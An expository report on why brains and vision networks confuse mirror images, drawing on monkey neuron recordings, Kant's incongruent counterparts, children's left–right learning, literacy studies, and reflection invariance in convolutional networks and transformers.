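Signals from the eyes pass through a series of brain areas. Cells in the early areas respond to simple features in a small part of the visual field, and cells in the later areas respond to whole objects. The last stages of object recognition take place in the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. Researchers have found individual cells there that respond similarly to a shape and its reflection.

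Logothetis and colleagues trained two monkeys to recognise computer-generated objects, some like bent wire and others like lumpy blobs, and recorded from 970 cells. Of these, 61 responded to particular views of an object the monkey had learned. Most preferred a single view, but five responded most strongly to two views 180 degrees apart. All five did this for wire objects whose outline from behind was nearly a reflection of their outline from the front. These cells responded alike to two views of one object, as we would expect if brains treat reflections as the same because it is useful, but there were only five of them.

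Rollenhagen and Olson made a more direct comparison by recording cells in the same part of the macaque brain. The cells responded more alike to left–right mirror images than to up–down ones, wherever in the visual field the shapes appeared. This difference emerged within 20 milliseconds of the start of the response, so it is unlikely to depend on any slow process of remembering or naming. Rollenhagen and Olson regarded it as a direct counterpart of mirror-image confusion in perception.

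The most detailed evidence comes from faces. Macaques have several small patches of cortex in which most cells respond to faces. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao recorded cells in four of these patches while showing two monkeys pictures of 25 people, each with the head in eight positions.

| Patches | Average delay before cells responded | Response to head position |
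|---|---|---|
| Two middle patches | 88 milliseconds | Cells preferred particular views, such as the left profile only |
| Anterior lateral patch | 104 milliseconds | Many cells responded to both profiles and much less to the front view |
| Anterior medial patch | 124 milliseconds | Cells responded to a person from almost any angle |

In the anterior lateral patch, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to one of the profiles as to the front of the face. On average, their response to the other profile was 92% as strong. Of 57 cells then tested with a much wider range of head positions, 43 had two separate response peaks at reflected positions. The response delays suggest that signals pass from the middle patches to the anterior lateral patch and then to the anterior medial one. If so, combining reflected views is a step towards recognising someone from any angle, and the brain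 loses information about which way the face is pointing as part of that process.

Bodily symmetry alone doesn't produce cells like these. In a symmetrical brain, a cell on the left that prefers left profiles must have a counterpart on the right that prefers right profiles, but no single cell has to respond to both unless the two signals are combined. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, a paper on similar responses in artificial networks, describes one proposal for how this happens. Later visual areas have more connections between the hemispheres, and their cells respond to more of the visual field, so the wiring alone could combine signals from reflected views.

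Imaging studies suggest a similar sequence in people. Dilks and colleagues found that an object area towards the back of the brain was sensitive to reversal, while one further along was less so. Corballis describes a study in which an earlier face area distinguished left from right and later ones did not. The brain evidently registers which way a shape faces, then discards that information to recognize the shape, which would explain why a child can trace a b correctly and still get its name wrong.

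But the human evidence on faces is disputed. *Resolving discrepant conclusions regarding the representation of mirrorsymmetric face views* argues that some of it may be an artefact. Front and side views of a face differ in simple visual features, which can make a brain area respond more strongly to one than to the other. If both profiles produce a weak response, a measure sensitive to overall strength will rate them as similar, even if the area plays no part in recognising reflections. When the researchers modelled this, the apparent mirror symmetry showed up with some measures and not with others. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, from 2025, still lists this as an open disagreement. The objection is weaker against the results on objects, because Dilks and colleagues tested the effect of reversing a picture rather than comparing front views with side views.

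It is also unclear whether these cells cause people to confuse mirror images. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* notes that only a small proportion of cells in this part of the monkey brain respond similarly to left–right mirror images, and that the proposed link with children's letter reversals had never been tested directly.

### Which explanations need a symmetrical body

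The symmetry argument and the theory of reversed memories apply only to a creature or machine with matching halves, and the theory also requires connections between mirror-image points. The explanation based on usefulness applies more widely, because any learner that must recognise things from both sides would benefit from ignoring reflection, whatever its body is like.

Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016) proved in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* that a learner can acquire this kind of response just by looking at symmetrical things. Their model cell receives images of a face turning from left profile to right profile. Because faces are nearly symmetrical, the sequence includes each view's reflection. The cell multiplies each part of an image x by a weight, adds the results and squares the total, so its response is (w·x)², where w is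 the list of weights.

The researchers chose Oja's rule to change the weights. It is a version of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. Under this rule, the weights settle into one of the main patterns by which the images differ from each other. Since reflecting the whole set of images leaves it unchanged, each of these patterns must either be symmetrical, with Rw = w, or change sign when reflected, with Rw = −w. So w·(Rx) equals either w·x or −w·x, and because squaring removes the sign, the cell responds equally to a view and its reflection.

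The proof depends on the learning rule, but not on hemispheres or the shape of the learner's body. When the researchers simulated a different rule, independent component analysis, they did not get the same result. The proof therefore shows that experience of symmetrical objects can be enough, but not that monkeys' brains work this way.

Two findings limit how much visual experience can explain why brains treat a shape and its reflection as the same. Corballis cites recordings from infant monkeys in which cells already responded to both a face and its reflection, although even an infant has seen some faces. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (Korczyk, Rączy and Szwed, 2026) reports brain scans of 18 people, blind from birth, as they felt pairs of everyday objects such as toothbrushes and combs. Two different objects produced a stronger brain response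 than two identical ones. A mirrored pair produced about the same response as an identical pair, including in areas that sighted people use for vision.

Sight is therefore not necessary for this kind of equivalence. But an experimenter has to turn a real comb round to put it in the mirrored position, so the result may be due to tolerance of rotation as much as of reflection. Usefulness and learning also remain possible explanations, since blind people handle objects from both sides too.

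The explanations make different predictions about what would end the confusion. No reward can get a creature to name b and d reliably as long as it stays perfectly symmetrical. A learner that ignores reflection only because direction has never mattered should start to distinguish mirror images once something depends on telling them apart, if an earlier stage of its processing still preserves direction.

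## The concepts of left and right, and how people acquire them

### Whether words alone can define left

The area formula gives +1 for b and −1 for d only if the x-axis runs to the right, so anyone who uses it to define "right" must already know which way right is. Most definitions avoid this circularity by mentioning a familiar object. Cox (2014), in *Reflections in a Mirror*, offers one that uses the Earth, in which an object's right side is the side to the east when the object is upright and facing north. Anyone on Earth can use this definition because they can find east by watching the sun rise, but it would be useless to someone who had never been here.

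In a 1768 essay, *Concerning the Ultimate Ground of the Differentiation of Directions in Space*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant used the difference between left and right to argue that space exists independently of the things in it, as Newton believed, and is not just a set of relations between bodies, as Leibniz believed. Kant held that if the first thing ever created were a single human hand, it would have to be either a left hand or a right hand. The distances between its parts can't determine which, because they are the same in both. Its relations to other bodies can't either, because there are none. Kant concluded that the difference must lie in how the hand relates to space. Otherwise, if a human body appeared later, the hand would fit equally well on either arm, which is impossible.

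Huggett (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, replies that the lone hand is neither left nor right. On this view, handedness depends on how bodies fit each other, as a hand fits only one glove of a pair. Once the body appears, the hand will match one of its two hands, and people can call the matching hands either "left" or "right". The lone hand doesn't determine in advance which one it will match, but it also doesn't determine how far away the body will be, and nobody thinks it needs a hidden property to fix that distance.

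*The Meaning and Facets of 'Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) explains that the mathematician Kurt Reidemeister had made a similar point in more general terms. Some facts about a pair of objects, such as the distance between two points or the opposite handedness of two hands, don't follow from any facts about each object alone.

These replies work for ordinary flat space, but some spaces are twisted. If we slide a flat b once round a Möbius strip, a loop of paper with a half-twist, it comes back as a d. Whether two shapes differ in handedness can therefore depend on the overall shape of the space they are in, so Kant may have been partly right that we can learn something about space from handedness. Severo (2011) notes in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts* that Kant gave up the main conclusion of his 1768 essay soon afterwards.

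Kant made a different claim in 1770, which matters more for concepts. Bennett (1970), in *The difference between right and left*, quotes it in English: a right hand and a left hand are interchangeable in every respect that words can express. According to *Dissertatio 15C Revisited*, most commentators have long rejected this claim because they think mathematics can describe the difference between the two hands. A few defend a weaker version, in which words and numbers can convey that two hands are opposite, for example by giving the coordinates of both on one grid, but can't convey which one is the left. The article defends Kant's stronger claim, partly because Kant counted mathematics as a form of intuition, so a description that uses coordinates isn't purely conceptual in his sense. On either version, a listener who has only the description won't know which hand to raise.

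The science writer Martin Gardner turned this into a puzzle about radio, which he called the Ozma problem. Suppose we are exchanging signals with people on a distant planet who have learned our language, but there is no asymmetrical object that both sides can look at. How could we tell them what we mean by "left"? Sending a picture doesn't work, because it arrives as a string of pulses, and a listener who lays out each row in the opposite direction will get the mirror image. *P-Violation Manifested at the Molecular Level* gives other examples from a version by the physicist Richard Feynman. We could describe English writing but not which way it runs, and if we described the human body, the listeners might put the heart on the wrong side.

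In 1952 Gardner considered whether a basic law of nature might distinguish left from right, and dismissed the idea as unthinkable. Five years later physicists discovered such a law, as he recalls in a preface reprinted in *Martin Gardner and Physics*. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, and used a magnetic field to make its nuclei spin the same way. More electrons came out in one direction along the axis of spin than in the other. If you curl the fingers of your left hand the way the nuclei spin, your thumb points the way most of the electrons go. We could ask the listeners to repeat the experiment and tell them that the hand whose thumb points that way is the left one.

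*Pair and Impar, Even and Odd Form Fields and Electromagnetism* (2008) retells Feynman's caveat that an experiment with antimatter would give the opposite result. If we ever met the listeners and their leader held out a left hand to shake instead of a right, they could be made of antimatter, and touching them would be dangerous.

### What an anchor contributes

Even the cobalt experiment doesn't define left in words alone. The listeners have to observe their own cobalt, and the method works because that cobalt has the same asymmetry as ours. The cobalt is an anchor, something outside the description that fixes which of two opposites a word refers to. For most people the anchor is their own body, as when a parent taps a child's hand and says "this one is your left". The hay and straw on the recruits' legs were anchors too.

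An anchor settles which of two gloves to call "left", but it doesn't help anyone see that the gloves differ. The symmetrical creature described earlier could see which way a "b" faces, but it lacked one thing, a difference between its own two sides to attach a name to.

A child who knows which hand is the left one can work out many other cases, such as which glove is the left one, by trying it on. But some cases need a further convention. Huggett points out that people call a screw right-handed because of a rule relating the way the fingers curl to the way the screw moves, and the opposite rule would have worked just as well. If the world were full of irregular rocks that were identical except that they came in two mirror-image forms, we couldn't tell from the idea of a left hand which rocks to call left-handed.

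Naming scores can help distinguish people who have swapped the words "left" and "right" from people who can't detect handedness. Someone who has swapped the words can sort any heap of gloves perfectly but will call every left glove "right" and every right glove "left". They will score 0% on naming, and a single correction will fix all their mistakes. Someone who can't detect handedness will score about 50%, and telling them which glove is which won't help with the next pair.

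### One scene in three frames of reference

People who agree about which hand is the left can still disagree about what is "on the left", because they may be using different frames of reference. Suppose you are facing north across a table. A doll on the table faces you, and there is a ball to the east of it. The ball is to the right of the doll from where you stand, but it is on the doll's left.

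| Frame of reference | At the start | If you walk to the far side of the table | If only the doll turns round | If the whole table makes a half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your body | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| The doll's body | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| The compass | East | East | East | West |

Each change starts from the original scene. All three descriptions of that scene are correct, but each stays correct under different changes. A test that records only whether someone said "left" can therefore mark a correct answer wrong if the question doesn't specify a frame of reference.

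People can use the doll's frame because the doll has a front and a top. Cox argues that an object has a left and a right side only if it has both a front and a top. A car therefore has a left side of its own, but a ball does not. Huggett gives the example of Homer Simpson, whose hands are drawn too simply to distinguish palm from back and so have no handedness. We can still tell which hand is his left by imagining ourselves standing where he is.

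Some languages make little use of left and right to describe where things are. In the early 1990s Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson studied how people do this in Tenejapa, a Mayan community in southern Mexico. People there have words for the left hand and the right hand, but no expression for "to the left of". Instead, they say that one thing is uphill or downhill of another, based on the general slope of the land, even when the things are on flat ground. Brown and Levinson also found them strikingly indifferent to the difference between a shape and its mirror image.

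### How children learn the words

Children who speak English learn to talk about left and right, but it takes them years. In Geneva in the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget found that children could usually show their own left and right hands from about age five, and those of a person facing them from about eight. They couldn't reliably say how three objects in a row were placed to the left or right of each other until about eleven. The middle object is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other, so a child who thinks of "left" as a fixed property of a thing will have trouble with this task. These ages come from old tests and depend on the questions, but the order makes sense, because children start with left and right on their own bodies and then have to apply them from other positions.

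In *Flexible spatial memory in children*, Pitt, Aalaei and Gopnik tested 141 American children aged four to eight, with different groups doing different tasks. Children asked to place a toy, turn it or point were right 94% of the time when the instructions used words for front and back, and 76% when they used "left" and "right". In another task, children looked for the odd one out among four shapes on a tablet lying flat on a table. They found it 71% of the time when it was flipped towards or away from them, and 62% when it was flipped left to right. Guessing would have given 25%.

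The researchers then tested which frame of reference the children used when they weren't told which to use. In one task, an experimenter put a toy on one of five pads on a mat, and the child turned around and copied the arrangement on a second mat. If the toy had been on the child's left, a child who thought of it as "on my left" would put it on the left again, while one who thought of it as "on the side near the window" would put it on the right. In another task, the children learned a short dance and then performed it facing the opposite way.

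| Task | Left–right positions or steps | Front–back positions or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the toy's place or direction | 81% followed the room | 54% followed the child's body |
| Repeating the dance | 83% followed the room | 71% followed the child's body |

So the same children switched frames depending on the direction. The researchers argue that people use whichever frame makes the options easier to tell apart, and that children fall back on the room because they have trouble with left and right. Pitt and different colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in object memory among adults of the Tsimane', an Amazonian people. An alternative explanation is that the pads in front of the child also differed in distance, so the children could have told them apart as "near" and "far". The dance is less open to this objection, because the children had to remember their own movement rather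 than an object's location.

### How reading changes perception

Children learn to read while their brains are still developing, so their progress with mirror images could come from reading or from brain development. Comparing adults who learned to read at different ages, or never learned, helps separate these effects. Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014, *A cultural side effect*) tested 17 adults who had never learned to read, 15 who had learned only as adults and 15 who had learned at school as children. The three groups had similar social backgrounds and similar average ages, all about 50 or more.

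In another test, 12 of the adults who couldn't read had to call mirror images "different", and they were right only about 65% of the time. They had little trouble with the main experiment, where treating mirror images as the same helps. In that experiment, each person saw two pictures in turn and said whether they showed the same object, whichever way it faced. The table shows how much longer people took to answer "same" when the second picture was a mirror image of the first rather than an exact repeat.

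| Group | Objects that suggest which hand would pick them up | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned to read | 0 milliseconds | −21 milliseconds |
| Learned as adults | 28 milliseconds | 27 milliseconds |
| Learned as children | 34 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |

The readers noticed the reversal even though it didn't matter, and it slowed them down. Reversed pictures of familiar objects did not slow the adults who couldn't read, though reversed geometric shapes did. Since people who learned to read as adults resembled those who learned as children, the change seems to come from learning to read rather than from growing up. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so adults who join literacy classes may have differed from the others to begin with. But earlier experiments also found that adults who couldn't read had difficulty telling mirror images apart.

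The kind of writing may matter as well. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to distinguish b from d, but the Tamil script has no mirror-image letters. *How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system?* (Pegado, Nakamura and Hannagan, 2014) reports Eve Danziger and Eric Pederson's finding that people who could read Tamil still had difficulty telling mirror images apart. This suggests that being able to read is not enough to remove the difficulty, but it can't prove that mirror-image letters are responsible, because Tamil readers and Latin readers differ in many other ways.

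Brain scans of fluent readers show that the change is selective. Stanislas Dehaene, Felipe Pegado and colleagues studied a small area on the lower left side of the brain that comes to specialise in written words when people learn to read. They used the adaptation method described earlier, which shows what a brain area treats as a repeat, while people judged things unrelated to direction, such as whether an object was bigger than a computer screen. According to Kolinsky and Fernandes, the area treated a reflected picture as a repeat of the original, but not a reflected word or letter. Korczyk and colleagues found a similar split in touch among people blind from birth. A reversed comb counted as a repeat, but a reversed Braille letter did not.

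### Whether readers unlearn the equivalence or suppress it

Fluent readers clearly still treat a picture and its mirror image as equivalent. When they see a letter, however, the brain may no longer produce the reversed version, or it may still produce it and then suppress it.

Nakamura, Makuuchi and Nakajima (2014), in *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain*, tested these possibilities with magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a small part of the brain. Twelve Japanese adults decided whether two words or two drawings were the same, ignoring which way they faced. If the left word area suppresses reversed letters, disrupting it should make reversed words easier to match with the originals. Instead, a pulse there made people slower to match reversed words, relative to drawings. Pulses to the corresponding area on the right did not. The researchers concluded that the word area doesn't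 do the suppressing and probably relies on signals from other areas that register direction. Suppression could still happen elsewhere in the brain.

Evidence from the timing of brain responses conflicts. Pegado (2022), in *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning*, reports that skilled readers' brains distinguish reversed letters from normal ones within 150 milliseconds. Nakamura and colleagues cite an experiment in which briefly flashed normal and reversed letters still produced the same brain responses at about 250 milliseconds. If the early responses are the same, suppression is more plausible.

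Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo (2025), in *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students*, tested 18 Portuguese students with dyslexia and 20 without. A string of letters flashed too briefly to notice, then a second string appeared in capitals, and the student decided whether the second was a real word. Before JUDO, for example, the first string might be "judo", "jubo" (with the d reflected) or "jupo" (with the d rotated). Other words contained f, r or t, whose reflections aren't letters.

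Students with and without dyslexia both responded more slowly after a reflected b, d or p than after the correct spelling. A reflected f, r or t also slowed the students without dyslexia, but those with dyslexia responded about as fast as if the letter had been the right way round. Rotating the same letters did slow the students with dyslexia, so they weren't simply insensitive to odd-looking letters. The data were about eight times as likely if reflecting f, r and t had no effect on them as if it had one, which is fairly strong evidence. The direct comparison between the two groups gave weaker evidence (p = 0.035 on a one-tailed test).

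The students with dyslexia had therefore learned to distinguish reflections automatically where a mistake would turn one letter into another, but not where it was harmless. Typical readers go through the same stage. In an earlier study by Fernandes and others, reflected letters did not impair the performance of children in second to fourth grade on this kind of task. Reflected b, d and p began to impair it in fifth grade, and reflected f, r and t did so by the end of sixth grade. Most of these children could presumably tell b from d when asked, so they seem to keep treating reflections as equivalent in fast, automatic reading for years after they stop making obvious mistakes.

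None of this shows whether equivalence for letters eventually disappears or remains under suppression.

### Why the difference begins to matter

Learning to tell b from d doesn't seem to require a new ability to see direction. Pegado and colleagues cite evidence that adults who can't read distinguish mirror images as well as readers do when they use vision to guide an action, but do badly when they only have to compare pictures. They can see the difference but have had no need to use it to recognise things. The conventions of writing create that need, because swapping b for d turns "bad" into "dad".

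Children are unlikely to learn to tell b from d just by looking at print, because they see plenty of both and neither direction looks wrong. Pegado and colleagues suggest that the missing information comes from outside vision, since the two letters have different sounds and take different hand and mouth movements to write and pronounce. They cite experiments in which people who learned new characters by handwriting were better at telling them from their mirror images than people who learned by typing.

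A classroom trial that Pegado describes tested the idea more directly. Researchers randomly assigned first-grade children either to a placebo or to training that linked each mirror-image letter to its sound and to the movements for writing and saying it. The training reduced letter confusion, and when the children napped afterwards, their reading speed doubled. The trial shows that this kind of teaching works, but because it combined several kinds of practice, we can't tell which of them the children needed.

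Naming a direction can help children tell a figure from its reflection even before they know the words "left" and "right" well. In 2008 Banchiamlack Dessalegn and Barbara Landau showed four-year-olds a square split into two colours, such as red on the left and green on the right. A moment after it disappeared, the children had to pick it out from a small set, and they often chose its reflection. They did better when told that the red was on the left, but not when told that the square was "a dax".

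In a later experiment, Dessalegn and Landau found that it also helped to say that the red was prettier than the green, which gives no information about direction. This suggests that the benefit didn't depend on children remembering the word "left" and using it to check their choice. The helpful sentences all gave the two colours different roles. The children could evidently see the arrangement well enough to use such a hint, and the sentence helped them remember it for the second or so that the task required. Having the concept of left requires much more, because a child must also apply it to new objects and from other people's positions.

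## How reflection invariance arises in vision networks

If a vision network confuses mirror images, the cause must lie in its design, its training images or the task. The symmetry argument and the theory of reversed memories don't apply, because a network has no body or hemispheres. Researchers can change the design, the images or the task while holding the other two fixed, which they can't do with a child.

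### An index of mirror-image confusion

A network that sorts photographs into categories never has to call a letter "bee" or "dee", so researchers can't count its naming errors. They can measure how far apart a layer's representations of two pictures are, with the same distance formula as for points on a page, applied to longer lists of numbers. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, used these distances to define a mirror confusion index:

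(d_updown − d_leftright) / (d_updown + d_leftright)

Here d_updown is the distance between the layer's responses to a picture and to its up–down reflection, and d_leftright is the same distance for the left–right reflection. If the distances are 6 and 4, the index is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2. The index would be 0 if both reflections changed the response equally, and 1 if the left–right reflection didn't change it at all, so 0.2 is far from invariance to left–right reflection.

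The test pictures showed 50 objects, plus the same objects turned by 90°. A tall, thin object may overlap more with its left–right reflection than with its up–down one, so even raw pixel values could give a positive index. The turned copies correct for this. Turning the object swaps the two reflections, so in raw pixels the turned copy's index has the same size and the opposite sign, and the two average to zero. Averaging also addresses the problem Gregory and McCloskey raised about tests on people, since any effect tied to an object's own long axis would cancel in the same way.

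Jacob and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16, a network trained to sort 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The index rose through the layers of the trained network but not in a copy with random weights, so the network's design alone can't explain the rise. Four other trained networks also had the effect.

For comparison, the researchers calculated a monkey value from Rollenhagen and Olson's recordings, and it is also positive. The matching sign means more than any similarity in size, because the monkey value comes from average differences in firing rate, with a different set of pictures, while the network value comes from distances across a whole layer.

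Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the test to 32 networks. The networks varied in design and in whether they were trained on pictures of objects, scenes or faces, and a few were trained without labels. At the layer just before the output, the index was positive in all of them. Plain vision transformers, a newer design, came closest to the monkey value. But any index above zero counted as mirror confusion, so the result shows how common the effect is, not how strong.

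### How pooling removes direction

The index shows that left–right reflections change a network's response less, but not why. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Amirhossein Farzmahdi and colleagues worked out a mechanism for one family of networks.

A convolutional network slides small patterns of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out like the picture that shows how well the filter matches at each place. Suppose one filter matches noses in profile, whichever way they point, and its map is only four cells wide. A face looking right might give (0, 0, 5, 1). Reflecting the face reverses the numbers to (1, 5, 0, 0). The map is therefore equivariant, and a later layer could still use it to determine which way the face was looking.

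Later, the network pools the map by combining all the cells into one number. The average is 1.5 for both faces and the largest value is 5 for both, so the direction is lost whichever one the network passes on. In symbols, if f gives the map for an image x, R is the reflection and h is the pooling step, then h(f(Rx)) = h(R f(x)) = h(f(x)).

This works only if the filter matches noses pointing either way. A filter for noses pointing right might give (0, 1, 0, 0) for the reflected face, and the average would fall from 1.5 to 0.25. Adding a second filter for noses pointing left doesn't help, because the two averages would be 1.5 and 0.25 for the original face and 0.25 and 1.5 for its reflection, which a later layer could easily tell apart. This pair of filters is equivariant by Lenc and Vedaldi's definition, because one fixed rule (reverse both maps and swap them) turns the response to a picture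 into the response to its reflection. Pooling removes the direction only if reflecting the picture turns each map into its own reversal, which is a stricter condition than equivariance.

The design of a convolutional network does not guarantee that a reflected picture will produce reversed copies of the original picture's feature maps. Farzmahdi and colleagues measured how similar the maps were to reversed copies in AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet. The similarity increased through the convolutional layers. It was greatest for left–right reflections, smaller for up–down ones and smallest for quarter-turns. In an untrained AlexNet, it declined after the first layer.

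Reflection invariance stayed low through the convolutional layers and then jumped at the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every position in every feature map. When the researchers replaced that layer with an average over space, the left and right profiles of a face still produced similar responses. So averaging is enough at this stage, without any special arrangement of weights, provided the earlier layers supply the right kind of features.

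In another experiment, the researchers kept only the quarter of the pixels that most affected the units with mirror-symmetric responses, then shuffled the remaining pieces of the picture. The units' responses stayed largely mirror-symmetric. Pooling would produce this result because it discards the arrangement of the cells. For example, (5, 0, 1, 0) also averages 1.5.

### What the labels contribute

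Farzmahdi and colleagues used a different measure, the mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning index, to compare networks with the face cells that Freiwald and Tsao recorded in monkeys. They showed each network nine views of an object, from one profile to the other, and made a table of how much a layer's response differed between every pair of views. They then reversed the order of the columns, which replaces each view with its reflection, and correlated the new table with the original. If a layer responds similarly to the two profiles but differently to the front, the tables match and the index is close to 1. If it responds similarly to every view, the table contains mostly noise and the index is close to 0.

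The test covered 225 objects in nine categories. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, AlexNet's index was below 0.1 in every convolutional layer and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer on. Cars and boats had a high index from the start, probably because their fronts and backs look alike as well as their left and right sides. Fruits and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry, had a low index throughout. In the untrained network, the index was roughly constant across layers.

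The most informative experiment compared four networks that had the same design and differed only in what they learned. The researchers then tested all four on faces, which none of the training sets included as a category.

| Training pictures | Categories | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Ten kinds, all roughly symmetrical | Considerable |
| House numbers | Ten digits | Very low |
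| House numbers, half of them reflected | Ten digits, with a reflected 7 still counted as a 7 | Considerable |
| House numbers, half of them reflected | Twenty, with a reflected 7 in a category of its own | Low |

The two networks were trained on the same half-reflected house numbers but with different labels. The network trained to give a digit and its reflection the same label later responded alike to the left and right profiles of a face, while the network trained to give them different labels did not. Training on reflections was therefore not enough for these networks. The task also had to require them to ignore the difference. This is good evidence for the explanation based on usefulness, at least in a learner that pools over space, because only the usefulness of direction differed between the networks.

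Leibo and colleagues' model, described earlier, develops reflection invariance without labels, from pictures that include the reflection of each view. The network with twenty categories had training pictures about as symmetrical as that, but it learned by reducing its labelling errors, and distinguishing reflections helped reduce those errors. Similar responses can evidently arise in at least two ways.

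The two mechanisms also differ in where in the picture they work. Suppose Leibo's rule has produced the symmetrical weights (1, 2, 2, 1). The weighted sum is 11 for both the map (0, 0, 5, 1) and its reverse, (1, 5, 0, 0). But if a nose occupies only the two cells on the left, as in (5, 1, 0, 0), the sum is 7, and reversing the nose in place gives (1, 5, 0, 0) and a sum of 11. The cell's output therefore stays the same only when the reflection is across the middle of the picture. Pooling gives an average of 1.5 for all three maps. Farzmahdi and colleagues report that their networks tolerated reflection across the whole visual field, which is closer to how the monkey cells behave.

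Neither mechanism shows that a learner must treat left and right profiles alike to recognise faces. Leibo and colleagues tested whether their model could tell if two face images showed the same person, and it did about as well as a model that simply stored separate views. Several other learning rules also produced tolerance to changes of view, without an intermediate stage of mirror symmetry. Training also matters. In their reply to reviewers, Farzmahdi and colleagues report a low index for a network trained to identify people from mostly frontal photographs, although its design is much like that of VGG-16.

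In *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025) object that simple properties of the test images could produce some of the apparent symmetry. Farzmahdi and colleagues had equalised brightness and contrast across views to prevent this, but Ramirez and colleagues reply that such controls don't work well because trained networks give extra weight to the centre of a picture, where the useful features usually are. The objection casts doubt on the exact index values and on the comparison with monkeys. It seems less able to explain the house-number results, since all four networks processed the same test images and differed only in their training.

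### Why two measures disagree about transformers

Farzmahdi and colleagues found that the tuning index peaked at the pooling or fully connected layers of every convolutional network they tried, but a vision transformer did not show this pattern. Rajesh and colleagues found mirror confusion in all their transformers. These results need not conflict, because the two indices measure different things. The table calculates both indices for three imaginary networks, using the distance between a network's responses to a face in profile and to another picture of the same face.

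| Imaginary network | Distance to the other profile | Distance to the front view | Distance to the upside-down profile | Mirror confusion index | Tuning index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the views apart | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | Negative |
| Merges the two profiles only | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Near 1 |
| Merges all the upright views | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Near 0 |

A transformer would have mirror confusion without mirror-symmetric tuning if it kept all the views apart or if it merged them all. Either case would fit both papers. The network closest to the monkey value is also not necessarily the most confused, since another network can miss that value by having an index above it.

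Transformers plausibly keep mirror-image views apart because of how they handle position. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a position code that marks where in the image the patch lies. In the usual design, the network learns these codes during training, as *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes. In a convolutional map, a nose's position is recorded only by the cell it falls in, so averaging the cells loses it. In a transformer, position is part of the numbers, so later layers can combine it with the content into a signal for "nose on the right" that survives averaging.

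Standard vision transformers also have no built-in symmetry, as Ông and Bökman (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, which proposes a design that has it. The transformers inside some vision-language models do preserve direction. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), reversing their position codes from left to right, with every pixel unchanged, altered 83–95% of the left–right answers in the main test. Those models were trained differently from the classifiers in the two studies, so this evidence is only indirect. The choice of layer may also matter, since *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025) argues that information about an object's pose may be stronger in a transformer's middle layers than in its last one.

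Transformers can learn to ignore reflection when their training calls for it. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers without position codes to classify three-dimensional shapes made of points. The networks learned to ignore rotations and reflections from a modest number of altered copies of the shapes, but did much worse with changes that distort angles.

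The researchers traced this to attention, the step in which a transformer calculates how much each point should draw on every other. In the simplest case, the score for two points is proportional to the product of their x-coordinates plus the product of their y-coordinates (and of any further ones). In the letter b at the start of this report, the top of the stem is at (0, 2) and the bowl is at (1, ½), which gives 0 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 1. In the d, the bowl is at (−1, ½), which gives 0 × (−1) + 2 × ½ = 1. These scores depend only on lengths and angles, so they are the same for a b and a d. Rotation doesn't change them either, so a transformer could arrive at such scores by learning to ignore rotation, and its attention would then ignore handedness as a side effect.

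### Reflected copies in the training data

A much more mundane reason why a network might confuse mirror images is that it was trained on flipped pictures. Engineers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of the pictures under the same labels, a practice called data augmentation. A common method is to flip each picture left to right with a probability of one half. A flipped horse is still a horse, so the engineer gets new examples without collecting more pictures. Lin and colleagues point out that this method treats a picture and its reflection as equally likely to occur, and introduces errors wherever that is false.

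It is false for letters. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of b and 100 of d, and random flipping reverses half of each. The pictures that now look like b are 50 real b's with the label "b" and 50 flipped d's with the label "d". If the network gives "b" a probability of p for such a picture, the usual penalty is −log p when the label is "b" and −log(1 − p) when it is "d". The average penalty is

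−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½. With natural logarithms, answering 50:50 costs 0.69 on average, and answering "b" with 90% confidence costs 1.20. The same holds for the pictures that look like d. No amount of further training will improve on 50:50, even if the early layers record perfectly well which side the bowl is on. With one picture in ten flipped, the best answer would be 90:10.

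The network learned to treat mirror images alike from its training labels, whereas no teacher tells a child that half of the b's on a page are d's.

Flipping causes another problem when the training pictures come with captions. If a caption says that a cup is to the left of a plate, flipping the picture makes it false. Swapping "left" and "right" would correct that caption, but it would also turn "right behind the bus" into "left behind the bus". *Augment the Pairs* (2023) warns that simple swapping introduces errors, and suggests leaving a picture unflipped if its caption contains either word. Its keyword list for this purpose includes compounds of "left" and "right" with parts such as "-most" and "upper-".

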